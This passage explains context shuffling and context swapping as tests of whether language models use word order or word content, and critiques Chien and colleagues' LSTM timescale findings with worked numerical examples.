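# Context shuffling and context swapping as tests of whether a language model relies on word order or on content

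## What do shuffling and swapping a context each change?

Context shuffling and context swapping both alter a language model's *context*, the text before the point where a researcher measures something, to find out what the model uses from it. Shuffling keeps the words of the context but puts them in random order. Swapping replaces the context with another coherent passage. The words after the context stay the same, so any change in how the model handles them must come from the alteration.

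Before these methods were used on language models, neuroscientists had scrambled films and spoken stories, and had given two groups of people the same stretch of a story after different beginnings to see which brain regions kept responding differently. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, shuffled and replaced a language model's context to see how its predictions worsened. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, applied the neuroscientists' approach to individual components of a language model and named the two manipulations together. Shuffling is still used, and Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, apply it to the written-out reasoning of recent models.

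### Prediction, hidden states and units

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the words so far. After "he thanked", a model might give "her" a probability of 0.25, "them" a somewhat lower one and "purple" almost zero. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes how the model is trained on a large body of text. At each position in the text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error in predicting the next word.

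The *loss* measures that error as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. If three successive words get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among four words each time. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

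Network designs differ in how earlier words reach the prediction. A *recurrent network* processes text one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which it updates at every word. Each position in the list is a *unit*, with one value at each word. Jurafsky and Martin give the simplest form of the update as

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W eₜ)

Here eₜ is a list of numbers representing the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous word, U and W are weights that stay fixed after training, and g is a non-linear function. The network computes its next-word probabilities from hₜ, so anything it retains about a word from a page ago has to be in the few hundred or few thousand numbers that make up hₜ. The University of Washington lecture slides *Language Modeling, Transformers* list this fixed-size memory as one of the problems of sequential processing.

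The recurrent networks that matter here are mostly *long short-term memory* networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell state, and learned "gates" that control how much of it survives each word. In the notation of Chien and colleagues,

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

where ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit, cₜ₋₁ is the old cell state and c̃ₜ is the new material from the current word. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ take values between 0 and 1, which depend on the current word and on the previous hidden state. A unit whose forget gate stayed at 0.9 would still hold about 35% of its old value after ten words. At 0.5 it would hold a tenth of one per cent. Units in the same network can thus differ enormously in how long they carry context.

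A *transformer*, the design behind most current large language models, keeps separate vectors for earlier words instead of having to compress them into one such list. At each word, its self-attention layers compute a weighted mixture of these vectors. It can therefore use a name from forty words back in one step, whereas a recurrent network would have to preserve the name through forty updates. Transformers also have hidden states, one per layer at every word, but the context is stored in the states at earlier words as well as the current one. Information about order usually comes from a position signal that the network combines with each word.

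### One sentence with three contexts

The sentences that Chien and colleagues used in their main experiment have two parts, with ", and" as the joint between them. Here is an invented one of the same form:

| Condition | Context | Shared segment |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The queen warned the old fisherman about the storm | , and he thanked her before he rowed back to the island. |
| Shuffled | about the fisherman storm the warned old queen the | , and he thanked her before he rowed back to the island. |
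| Swapped | A young lawyer sold two paintings to the museum | , and he thanked her before he rowed back to the island. |

The *shared segment* is the passage on which measurements are taken, and the model processes the same one after each context. The *intact context* is the text that preceded the shared segment in its source.

Chien and colleagues define context-swapping as "substituting alternative meaningful contexts" and context-shuffling as "permuting the words in the prior context to disrupt inter-word structure". Because a swapped context must be meaningful, it is coherent, meaning its words form grammatical, connected text. In one condition, Chen and colleagues replace each word with one drawn at random according to word frequency. This is not a swap in Chien and colleagues' sense, because it removes coherence along with the original words. Many papers call both swapping and random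 word substitution "replacement", so readers can't tell from the label alone which was used.

Coherent swaps also come from different places. Chien and colleagues draw the new context from elsewhere in the same novel, *Anna Karenina*, and Khandelwal and colleagues take a sequence of matching length from the training text. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, stay much closer to the original. They put in the 512 tokens that come just before the context in the same document. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words on which most current models operate.)

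Shuffles vary in what they move. O'Connor and Andreas permute whole words, even though their model works on tokens. Shuffling tokens would scatter the pieces of a word like "fisherman", destroying the word as well as the order. Other versions permute groups of three words or whole sentences. Unless stated otherwise, context shuffling here means putting all the words of the context in random order.

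### What each manipulation preserves and destroys

| Property of the intact context | After shuffling | After swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity (*lexical content*: which words occur, in whatever order) | Preserved, including how often each word occurs | Destroyed, apart from common words such as "the" that happen to recur |
| Word order | Destroyed | Original order gone; the new passage has a natural order of its own |
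| Grammatical relations | Destroyed, apart from chance survivals | Original relations gone; the new passage has intact ones |
| Topic | Largely preserved | Usually changed; partly preserved if the new passage comes from nearby |
| Closeness of associated words | Disrupted | Natural, but between different words |
| Position of each word relative to the measured point | Changed for most words | Original words gone; total length the same only if the researcher matches it |
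| Fit with what follows | Weakened | Mostly destroyed |

Researchers usually shuffle a context because shuffling preserves its words and topic (see the rows on word identity and topic). *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses scrambled context as a baseline because it keeps the vocabulary and topical content but not the arrangement. In the example, "queen", "fisherman" and "storm" all remain, but the reader can no longer tell who warned whom, or about what.

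Shuffling also changes how close words are to each other, which is easy to overlook. "Old" is next to "fisherman" in the intact context and four places away in the shuffled one. A model might have learned that these words tend to occur close together without having learned any grammar, and shuffling disrupts that pattern too.

Shuffling also changes how far words are from the shared segment. The shuffle moves "queen" six places nearer to it and "storm" five places further away. In a unit with its forget gate at 0.9, a word's contribution is nearly twice as strong at the start of the shared segment if the word is six places nearer. A shuffle can therefore change a recurrent network's state even if the network makes no use of sentence structure. Distance also matters for prediction. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) points out that shuffling a long stretch often moves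 the most recent words, which are the most useful for predicting the next one, far back into the context.

The "Fit with what follows" row is the one where the two contexts go wrong in different ways. After the swap, "he" could just about refer to the lawyer, but "her" has no one to refer to and there is no reason to expect an island. After the shuffle, the pronouns can plausibly refer to someone and the island is not very surprising, but the words no longer form a statement that the second half could continue.

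### The question, and why the pair does not settle it cleanly

Researchers use shuffling and swapping together to test whether the network's state depends on which words occurred or on those words forming a structured sequence.

Suppose each unit depended on only one property of the context. A unit that depended on which words had occurred would have the same value after the intact and shuffled contexts, but a different value after the swapped one. A unit that depended on whether the preceding text was grammatical would change after the shuffle but not after the swap. A unit that depended on who had warned whom would change after both. The two manipulations would then be enough to tell these three kinds of unit apart.

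Real units may not be pure, and for those units the difference between the two reactions does not identify the cause, because shuffling and swapping differ in every row of the table. If a unit reacts more strongly to the swap, the cause may be the new words, the new topic, or the worse fit between "her" and anything before it. If it reacts more strongly to the shuffle, the cause may be the loss of grammar, the separation of "old" from "fisherman", or the new position of "queen".

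The problem remains even if the seven rows are reduced to two factors, the words and their coherence. The intact context has the original words in coherent form. Of the two factors, shuffling changes only the coherence and swapping changes only the words, so the shuffled and swapped contexts differ in both. Getting from one to the other by changing one factor at a time would take a fourth context, a shuffled version of the swapped passage ("two museum a sold the lawyer paintings young to"). Even then, topic would still change with the words, and position would still change with the shuffle.

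More selective shuffles keep part of the original order. Barenholtz includes a condition that shuffles whole sentences but keeps the word order within each one, which preserves most grammatical relations. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) shuffles blocks of eight words, then four, two and one, separating more neighbouring words at each step. Wald (2026), in *Learning from Context*, keeps the first word and the words nearest the measured point in place and shuffles only the ones between them. Wald notes that repetition and topic can still affect how predictable the next word is.

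### Change in state and change in loss

Researchers measure the effect of an altered context either inside the network or at its output. Inside the network, they usually run the model twice over a shared segment, once after the intact context and once after an altered one, and compare each unit's values word by word. The *activation difference* is the absolute difference between the two values at the same word. A unit's *timescale* is the number of words it takes for that difference to halve within the shared segment. If a unit's two values are 0.8 apart when the shared segment begins and 0.4 apart five words later, its timescale is five words. Chien and colleagues based their experiment on this measure. Researchers can also compare whole state vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*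 does this for real and shuffled text.

The effect at the output is measured by the change in loss on the words that follow. Wald gives an invented example using the sentence "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the oven". Suppose a model gives "oven" a probability of 20% after the full context, 10% when the older words are in random order, and 5% when they are missing. Removing the older words then raises the loss by log(0.20/0.05) ≈ 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), and shuffling them raises it by log(0.20/0.10) ≈ 0.69. Half of what the older words contributed in this example therefore depended on their order. However, a higher loss does not always mean missing information, because a shuffled context is also *out-of-distribution input*, unlike anything in the model's training, and may make its predictions worse for that reason.

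The two measures can disagree. A recurrent network computes its predictions from its state, so identical states must give identical predictions, but two different states can still give the same loss. The units that differ may not affect the output, or the change may only move probability among words that did not come next. An activation difference also has no sign, because it is the distance between two states. A unit could carry a trace of the queen and her warning for twenty words without making "her" or "island" easier to predict.

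## How long does a network unit hold on to its context under each control?

Chien and colleagues measured the timescales of units in the top layer of an LSTM, using swapped contexts in the main experiment and shuffled contexts as a control. After a swap, the activation difference halved within two words in most units, but took more than seven words in a small minority. Most units had about the same timescale under shuffling, but some of those with the longest timescales under swapping had shorter ones under shuffling.

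### From scrambled stories to a shared segment

Both manipulations come from brain imaging. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows* (2011), Lerner, Honey and colleagues played a seven-minute story to people in a scanner intact, backwards, and with its words, sentences or paragraphs in random order. Words lasted 0.7 seconds on average, sentences 7.7 seconds and paragraphs 38 seconds. For each brain area, the researchers correlated one listener's activity over time with the average of the other listeners. A high correlation means the area responds to the story in much the same way in everyone.

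Early auditory cortex showed high correlations for every version, including the backward one. Some areas further along the auditory pathway responded reliably only when whole sentences were intact, and certain parietal and frontal areas only when at least the paragraphs were. Lerner and colleagues concluded that areas differ in their "temporal receptive window", the stretch of past input that can affect an area's present response.

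Chien and Honey (2020), in *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, set out to test another possible explanation for the result. People may engage less with a scrambled story, and engagement may matter more in higher areas than in sensory ones. Higher areas would then respond less reliably to scrambled speech even if they retained no earlier context.

Chien and Honey compared how two groups responded to the same speech when the speech before it differed. *Narrative event segmentation in the cortical reservoir* describes one group hearing a story in the order ABCD and the other in the order ACBD, so that one group heard D right after C and the other right after B. The correlation between the groups' responses was low at the start of a shared segment and rose as the segment went on. For each brain region, the researchers fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve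 to this rise and defined the region's alignment time as the point where the curve reached half its maximum.

Alignment took about 4 seconds in early auditory regions and 10 seconds or longer in some higher ones. Poor engagement could lower the correlation in higher regions but would not delay its rise, so the delay is good evidence that these regions retain information from earlier speech. The 4-second figure is not a direct measure of neural timing, because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity and blurs it over time.

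Chien and Honey also ran the comparison in reverse, with a shared beginning and different continuations, to see how fast the two groups' responses separated. If a region always mixed old context and new input in the same proportions, regions that aligned slowly should also separate slowly. In a simulation of such a system, alignment and separation times correlated at 0.99. In the brain data the correlation was −0.13, not significantly different from zero. The higher regions were slow to build up a shared context but could drop an old one quickly. Chien and Honey explain this with a gating mechanism that blocks the old context when the new input is surprising.

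### Measuring a unit's timescale

Chien and colleagues applied the shared-segment design to a word-level LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia sentences in 2018. The LSTM has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and two layers of 650 units each.

The test sentences came from Constance Garnett's translation of *Anna Karenina*. Since nineteenth-century fiction is not much like Wikipedia, the researchers kept only sentences that the model predicted fairly well, with a mean perplexity below 200. Each sentence also needed more than 10 words before the ", and" and a shared segment of more than 25 words. For each of the 77 sentences they used, they ran the shared segment after its real first half and again after 30 passages, each longer than 10 words, drawn at random from elsewhere in the novel. This gives 2,310 intact–swapped comparisons for every unit, which, unlike brain scans,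 contain no measurement noise.

The researchers first correlated each layer's whole cell-state vector across the two runs. The correlation was near zero while the contexts differed and rose during the shared segment. It rose more slowly in the second layer than in the first, which means the second layer retains context for longer, so the researchers then mapped single units in that layer.

For each unit they averaged the activation difference at each word of the shared segment, which gives a curve that usually falls. They then fitted a logistic function to it:

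Y(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) + d

Here x counts words from the start of the shared segment, L is the height of the drop, and x₀ is its midpoint. The steepness k is negative for a falling curve, and d is the level at which the curve flattens out. The researchers describe the timescale as the curve's "time-to-half-maximum" and print this formula for it:

timescale = ⌈Y⁻¹((Y(0) − Y(24)) / 2)⌉

Y⁻¹ gives the position at which the curve takes a certain value, and the brackets round that position up to a whole word.

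The formula does not quite match the description. The value halfway between Y(0) and Y(24) is half their sum, but the formula uses half their difference. The two are equal only if the curve falls to zero by word 24. Suppose a unit's activation difference falls from 0.8 to 0.2, with x₀ = 6 and k = −0.5. The curve reaches the halfway value of 0.5 at 7 words, half the starting value (0.4) at 8 words, and the formula's threshold of 0.3 at 10 words, all rounded up. If more than a third of the starting difference remains at word 24, the curve does not reach the formula's threshold within those 24 words. This could well happen, since some of the longer-timescale units still had a large activation difference after more than 20 words.

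Chien and colleagues' definition of Y⁻¹ has a second oddity. It takes the largest whole number at which the curve is below the threshold, but a falling curve is also below the threshold at every later word, so the definition cannot identify the crossing point. Both oddities are probably mistakes in writing up the formula, and they hardly matter for a unit whose difference vanishes in a word or two. For the slowest units, the number of words depends on which threshold the researchers used, and their published code is a better source for that threshold than the equation.

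The researchers left out 15 of the 650 units. One did not fit a logistic curve, and the other 14 either had no activation difference before the shared segment or had one that grew once the segment began. Excluding the units with growing differences is unfortunate, because a unit could behave that way if it were part of a circuit that stores something and uses it later. But a half-life makes no sense for a difference that grows, and 14 units are too few to change the overall result.

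### Timescales after a swapped context

Of the remaining 635 units, about 70% (roughly 445) had timescales under 3 words, and their activation difference dropped as soon as the shared segment began. Only about 13% (roughly 80) had timescales over 7 words, and the other 110 or so fell in between. In the example of the queen and the fisherman, a typical unit would have lost more than half of its activation difference by the time the model had processed ", and he" (the comma counts as a word).

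The functions of three of the units were already known. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues switched off units in the same network one at a time and found that unit 988 carries the information that a subject is singular and unit 776 that it is plural. The model needs this information to continue "the keys to the old cabinet" with "are". They also found that the activity of unit 1150, the "syntax unit", follows the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure. Chien and colleagues obtained a timescale of about 7 words for the syntax unit, which ranked 64th of the 635. Both number units had timescales of about 3 words, and Chien and colleagues ranked them 129th.

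Three words seems short for units that help with agreement over long distances. A likely reason is that the words after ", and" often start a new clause with its own subject, like "he" in the example, and the number of the new subject replaces that of the old one. The timescale measures how long material from before the split point survives in ordinary text, and the same unit might hold it for much longer if nothing replaced it. A timescale of three words is still enough to put a unit in roughly the top fifth of its layer, so most of the other units have even shorter timescales.

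The researchers repeated the mapping on a character-level LSTM that Hahn and Baroni had trained on Wikipedia text with the spaces removed. They mapped 1,012 units in its top layer, using 25 swapped contexts. Over 63% of the units had timescales under 3 characters, and fewer than 15% had timescales over 10. The slowest unit took 50 characters, or about ten English words, to lose half its activation difference.

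They also trained two comparison models on a smaller scale. One was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the other was an LSTM with only 100 units per layer. Both had a similarly small group of long-timescale units. When the researchers mapped the GRU after about 10 passes through the training text instead of 30, fewer units had long timescales, so these units seem to develop gradually during training. The GRU is weaker evidence than the main model, though, because the researchers did little to tune it and its perplexity was 118, compared with 52 for Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM.

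### Other texts, other split points and the full stop

To be useful, a timescale should not depend on using Tolstoy's text or the phrase ", and". Chien and colleagues checked the first by repeating the experiment with 500 long sentences from the Wikipedia test set. The new timescales correlated with the old ones at r = 0.82.

To check the second, the researchers split Wikipedia sentences after the 15th token, wherever that fell in the sentence, and swapped in the first 15 tokens of other sentences. The resulting timescales had a correlation of 0.83 with those measured at ", and". Another advantage of this version is that the intact and swapped contexts are equally long, whereas their lengths can differ in the main experiment. Both correlations are high, but they leave about 30% of the variance unshared, and the researchers note that several units had clearly longer or shorter timescales at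 the new split point. So a unit's rank from fast to slow is fairly stable, more so than its exact timescale in words.

When the researchers split the text at a full stop instead, most units had timescales near zero. They took 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from *Anna Karenina*, treated the first sentence of each pair as the context, and replaced it with other sentences from the novel. In the example, if the first half had ended "about the storm." and the shared segment had begun "He thanked her", most units would have had almost the same values whether the queen or the lawyer came before.

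The natural explanation is that a full stop pushes many of the forget gates towards zero, clearing the old cell state in one step, though the researchers did not examine the gates at that point. This would resemble Chien and Honey's finding that brain regions that were slow to align could still drop an old context quickly.

The reset at full stops may also come from the model's training text. Chien and colleagues could not run this test on the Wikipedia test set because it consists of unrelated sentences. If Gulordava and colleagues' training text also consisted of unrelated sentences, the words before a full stop never helped the model predict the words after it, so discarding them did not hurt its predictions. An LSTM trained on continuous text might behave differently. The LSTMs that Khandelwal and colleagues studied used about 200 words of context, which would normally cover several sentences,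 so they can't have discarded everything at each full stop.

Because of the reset, this network carries almost no measurable context from one sentence to the next. The shuffling control therefore mainly tests context within a sentence, and the long timescales are long only relative to the length of a single sentence.

### What the long-timescale units do

To see what role the long-timescale units play in the network, Chien and colleagues examined the connections between units in the top layer. At each word, a unit's value feeds into the input and forget gates of the other units, and the weights on these connections determine how strongly. The researchers counted a weight as strong if it was more than five standard deviations from the average for that unit, and found 258 strong connections in the layer.

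Units with longer timescales had more of these connections (r = 0.31), and the syntax unit had the most. Units that hold context for a long time therefore tend to influence what other units keep and discard. The correlation was somewhat weaker in the character-level model (r = 0.24) and absent from the GRU (r = −0.10) and the 100-unit LSTM (r = −0.05), so it is not a general property of recurrent language models.

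The researchers then picked out two groups of units. "Controller" units have medium to long timescales and are densely connected to each other. "Integrator" units have the longest timescales, and their connections resemble the layer's average. The researchers tested whether the groups matter for prediction by switching off 9 controllers or 10 integrators and comparing the result with switching off the same number of random units.

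Switching off the controllers lowered the probability of the actual next word much more than switching off random units did. The gap was 4.85 standard deviations (Cohen's d) across 100 batches of text. Switching off the integrators lowered it less than switching off random units did, except at the last word of a sentence, where it lowered it slightly more (0.34 standard deviations). At that position, switching off the controllers had less effect than switching off random units.

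The paper describes this analysis as preliminary, and the integrator effect is small, though it fits the idea that the integrators accumulate context that becomes useful late in a sentence. The controller result is much stronger and shows that the model's predictions depend on at least some of the units that retain context.

### The same measurement with a shuffled context

All the timescales so far come from comparing the intact context with a swapped one. To find out whether sentence structure mattered, Chien and colleagues mapped the timescales again with shuffled contexts, an idea they took from Khandelwal and colleagues.

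In the main text they write that they shuffled the words of the intact segment. In the appendix they write only that they shuffled the words "within the context segment", which could also mean the passage drawn from elsewhere in the novel.

It matters whether the intact context or the swapped passage was shuffled. If it was the intact context, the two runs differ only in word order. If it was the swapped passage, both controls introduced new words. Similar timescales would then mean that it makes little difference whether the new words form a sentence, and the experiment would not have tested the original words in a new order. The main text is clear on this point, so it is the better source.

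Most units had similar timescales under the two controls. Chien and colleagues take this to mean that the context representations "largely depend on the presence of individual words in the context" and not on those words forming a coherent sequence. This inference is doubtful, because a timescale measures how fast a difference fades, not how large it was at the start.

A subset of units had longer timescales with swapped contexts than with shuffled ones. For example, a hypothetical unit might take 12 words to lose half its activation difference after a swap but only 7 after a shuffle. The authors conclude that these units can maintain context over many words only if the context is a coherent sequence. They suggest that these units are a promising place to look for representations of syntax.

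The size of this subset is unclear. It is described as "several units" in the main text and as "almost all long-timescale units" in the appendix. The appendix wording could mean that nearly every unit in the subset has a long timescale, in which case the subset might be only a handful of units. It could also mean that the subset includes nearly every long-timescale unit in the layer. The subset could then be most of the 80 or so units with timescales over 7 words, and coherence would matter for most of what the network retains over longer stretches. The word "several" favours the first reading.

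The paper presents the comparison as a scatter plot, without statistics. It reports correlations of 0.82 and 0.83 for the other checks but none between swapping and shuffling. It also doesn't report how close two timescales must be to count as similar, how much longer the timescales in the subset were, or how many random orders were tried for each sentence. Some units will lie off the diagonal by chance, and only a second set of shuffles could show whether the same units do so again.

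The researchers switched off the controllers and integrators to see whether the model's predictions suffered, but they did not do the same with this subset. They report no shuffling results for the character-level model, the GRU or the smaller LSTM. For swapped contexts, they plot every unit's activation difference word by word, but for shuffled contexts they give only the timescales.

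## Do equal timescales under both controls mean that only the words matter?

They do not, because a timescale leaves out how large the difference between the two runs is at the start, and that size depends on what the unit took from the two contexts. Chien and colleagues may be right that most units in their LSTM respond to individual words rather than to coherent sequences of words, but equal timescales are not good evidence for it.

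This objection is based on how the method works, not on a published finding. No review or later paper seems to discuss the inference, and nobody seems to have run the experiment that would test it.

### A unit that responds only to which words occurred

Suppose a unit's value at the end of the context depended only on which words had occurred, as a tally would. The intact and shuffled contexts contain the same words, so the unit would have the same value at the end of both. Its activation difference would be zero when the shared segment began, so there would be no half-life to measure. Other units that the shuffle affected could pass a difference on to it later, but that difference would have to rise from zero before it could fall.

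After a swap, a unit that ignored word order would have different values in the two runs, and the difference could take any number of words to fade. The unit would therefore have a timescale under swapping but none under shuffling, where its values would start out the same. If Chien and colleagues excluded units without a starting difference from the shuffled comparison, as they did in their main analysis, such a unit would not appear in it.

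So every unit with a genuine timescale under shuffling had a different value after the shuffled context than after the intact one. This suggests that order affects most of the units, but it doesn't justify a conclusion nearly opposite to the paper's, because a timescale doesn't show whether the difference was big enough to matter. A unit's value might change by 0.5 after a swap and by 0.001 after a shuffle, and both differences might halve in five words.

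### Two differences of different size with the same half-life

A very simple unit is enough to see this. At each word it keeps 0.8 of its old value and adds a number that stands for the new word:

vₜ = 0.8 vₜ₋₁ + xₜ

*Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018) describes networks of "leaky" units that work in much the same way. Suppose a unit starts at zero, and at each word it keeps 0.8 of its value and adds that word's number. If the four words of the intact context have the numbers (1, 0, 0, 2), the unit's values are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 2.512. Shuffling the words to (2, 0, 1, 0) changes the final value to 1.824, and swapping in a context with the numbers (0, −1, 0, −1) changes it to −1.64.

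The shared segment then begins. Each of its words adds the same number in every run, so these additions cancel when one run is subtracted from another. All that remains is the old difference, which shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each word:

| Words of shared segment processed | Difference between intact and shuffled | Difference between intact and swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 4.152 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 3.322 |
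| 2 | 0.440 | 2.657 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 2.126 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 1.701 |

The swap changes the unit six times as much as the shuffle does, but both differences halve in about 3.1 words (log 0.5 / log 0.8). The two manipulations would look equivalent if we compared only their timescales.

The shuffle can also have a larger effect than the swap. If the intact context is (5, 0, 0, 0), the shuffled context (0, 0, 0, 5) and the swapped context (0, 0, 2, 1), the unit ends at 2.56, 5 and 2.6. The shuffle changes it by 2.44 and the swap by only 0.04, but both differences still halve in 3.1 words. The half-life depends only on the factor of 0.8, so it is the same whatever the context contains.

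The formula that Chien and colleagues published has the same property. It takes its threshold from the unit's own drop over the shared segment, so multiplying every value on the curve by six would also multiply the threshold by six, and the curve would cross it at the same word. This holds whichever threshold their code used, as long as it was a fraction of the unit's own starting value or drop.

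A unit that depends on grammar could also have equal timescales. For example, a unit's value at the end of the context might be 1 if the queen warned the fisherman, −1 if the fisherman warned the queen, and 0 if the text describes no such warning, and then shrink by a fifth at each later word. The shuffled context ("about the fisherman storm the warned old queen the") and the swapped one about the lawyer would both leave the unit at 0. Its value would therefore start 1 away from its value after the intact context in both cases, and both differences would halve every 3.1 words. Although this unit depends on who warned whom rather than on a tally of words, it would appear in the same place as the units described as word-driven in a plot of one timescale against the other.

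The leaky unit has no grammar, and shuffling affects it only because the words change position. Even a large difference after shuffling is therefore weak evidence that a model uses syntax. If the unit kept all of its old value instead of 0.8 of it, it would be a running total, ending at 3 after both the intact and the shuffled context and at −2 after the swapped one.

In a looser sense, the paper's conclusion describes the leaky unit well, because each word contributes independently of its neighbours. But the grammatical unit has the same timescales as the leaky unit, so we can't infer this independence from the timescales.

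### How far this carries over to an LSTM

In an LSTM the fraction that survives each word isn't fixed. The cell equation is cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ, with a forget gate f, an input gate i and new material c̃. Take a single unit, call the run with the intact context A and the run with the altered context B, and write Δ for the value in A minus the value in B. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

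Δₜ = fₜᴬ Δₜ₋₁ + (fₜᴬ − fₜᴮ) cₜ₋₁ᴮ + (iₜᴬ c̃ₜᴬ − iₜᴮ c̃ₜᴮ)

The first term is the part of the earlier difference between the two runs that remains after the model processes the word. The second arises if the runs lose old information at different rates, and the third arises if they add different new information for the same word.

If the gates and the new material depended only on the current word, the second and third terms would vanish, because both runs process the same word. After n words the difference would then be

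Δₙ = f₁ f₂ … fₙ Δ₀

Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, assume that the recurrent weights are negligible and derive the same product as the influence of an old state on a later one. The gates can vary from word to word, but the shared segment is the same under both controls, so the product is too. Under that assumption, the unit would have exactly the same timescale for any one sentence after a shuffle as after a swap, whatever the contexts contained.

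If the forget gate also stays constant, this becomes the leaky unit again. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, define a unit's timescale in this case as

T = −1 / log f

which is the number of words in which a stored value shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For f = 0.8 that is 4.5 words, which corresponds to a half-life of 3.1.

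Mahto and colleagues estimate the timescale T in trained models by averaging each unit's forget gate over ordinary test text, without altering any context. In a second kind of model, they set the timescales of many units before training by fixing a constant in the forget gate. Half the units in the first layer got a timescale of 3 words and the other half got 4, before any of them had learned to store anything. To the extent that an LSTM works in this simplified way, a unit's timescale doesn't show whether the unit stores words, word order or grammar.

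In a real LSTM, the gates depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current word, so the second and third terms don't vanish and the context can affect how long a difference lasts. Tallec and Ollivier therefore treat a gated unit's forgetting time as local, meaning that it changes with the input. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) makes a similar point about newer "selective" networks, which set their rate of decay from the input.

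Direct evidence of this comes from the LSTM that Chien and colleagues studied. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) recorded the gates of its two number units during sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". At the subject, the unit for singular subjects replaces its old value with the new one. Its input gate then closes to nearly 0, after a slight delay, and its forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb, so "cars" doesn't overwrite the number stored for "boy". The syntax unit has strong connections to both number units, which suggests that grammatical structure helps control how long they hold their values.

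Shuffling the context might leave the syntax unit in a different state when the shared segment begins. The number units might then forget at a different rate, even though they are processing the same words. For units like these, a difference between the two timescales could carry information about grammar.

More general results on recurrent networks don't settle how much the context matters. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network stable if, for any two states h and h′ and any input x,

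‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖ with λ < 1

where φ is the network's update. This describes the shared-segment design very closely: two states receive the same input, and the distance between them shrinks by at least a fixed factor. It also makes no reference to how the two states came about. However, the LSTM language models that Miller and Hardt trained met the condition only in a weaker sense. For their word-level model, the worst-case distance shrank reliably only over about 100 words of real text at a time, and Chien and colleagues' curves cover 25. Even in a stable network, the distance between whole states can shrink while the difference in a single unit grows for a while.

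The decay also doesn't have to be exponential. When Ohno and Kumagai measured how strongly inputs at each step affected the loss in recurrent networks, the effect fell exponentially with distance before training but not afterwards. Their tasks were recognising handwritten digits and human activities, so the result may not hold for language. Even so, the product of forget gates is best treated as an approximation that could fail in a trained model.

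How far the simple example applies to the LSTM therefore depends on the size of the second and third terms in each unit. Chien and colleagues could have checked this by recording the forget gates in both runs. If the gates were nearly identical from the first shared word on, equal timescales would follow from the network's design and would not be evidence about words or coherence.

### What the authors' reading gets right

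The results show that a difference in the network's response can persist even when one of the two contexts is incoherent. In most units, this difference fades at about the same rate as the difference between two coherent passages, rather than disappearing as soon as normal text resumes. This probably led to the claim that individual words are what counts.

But the difference can last even if the unit keeps nothing from the shuffled context. Suppose a unit has a value of 2 after the intact context and keeps 0.9 of it at each word, but drops to 0 immediately after a shuffled context. The difference then equals what remains of the intact value, which halves in 6.6 words. If a swapped context left the unit at −1 and this value faded at the same rate, that difference would also halve in 6.6 words. The two timescales would be equal even though the unit's value fades gradually after coherent text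 and resets immediately after incoherent text.

The claim that most units have similar timescales is also weaker than it sounds. About 70% of the units have timescales under 3 words after a swap, and the researchers count in whole words. These units could have had longer timescales under shuffling, but not much shorter ones. The comparison is more informative for slower units, and the exceptions seem to be among them.

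### Why a swap might outlast a shuffle

Some units are exceptions, with longer timescales under swapping, which Chien and colleagues attribute to coherence. But the swapped context also has different words, which could explain the longer timescales too.

Suppose the long-lasting part of a unit's value depends on which words occurred, and a short-lived part depends on which words came last. The intact and shuffled contexts have the same words, so the long-lasting part is the same in both runs and cancels out. Only the short-lived part is left, so the timescale is short. After a swap, the words are different, so the long-lasting part doesn't cancel out and the timescale is long.

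For example, suppose the long-lasting part keeps 0.9 of its value at each word and the short-lived part keeps 0.5. If a swap changes the long-lasting part by 3 and the short-lived part by 1, the total difference starts at 4 and takes just over four words to halve. If a shuffle changes only the short-lived part, the difference halves in one word. A single LSTM unit can combine two rates because other units, with their own timescales, influence its gates and the values it writes to its memory.

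If this explanation is right, a longer timescale under swapping suggests long-lasting memory for words, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion. A researcher who followed the paper's suggestion to look for syntax in these units might instead find that they track the topic.

The coherence explanation has a difficulty of its own. Both comparisons include the intact context, which is coherent, so a unit that retains coherent context should retain it in both. Take a unit that ends the intact context at 2 and keeps 0.9 of its value per word after coherent text but only 0.5 after incoherent text. What happens under shuffling depends on the sign of the other value:

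- If the shuffled context leaves the unit at −1, the difference starts at 3 and halves in about 3.4 words, compared with 6.6 for a swapped context that leaves it at −1. This is the pattern that the authors report.
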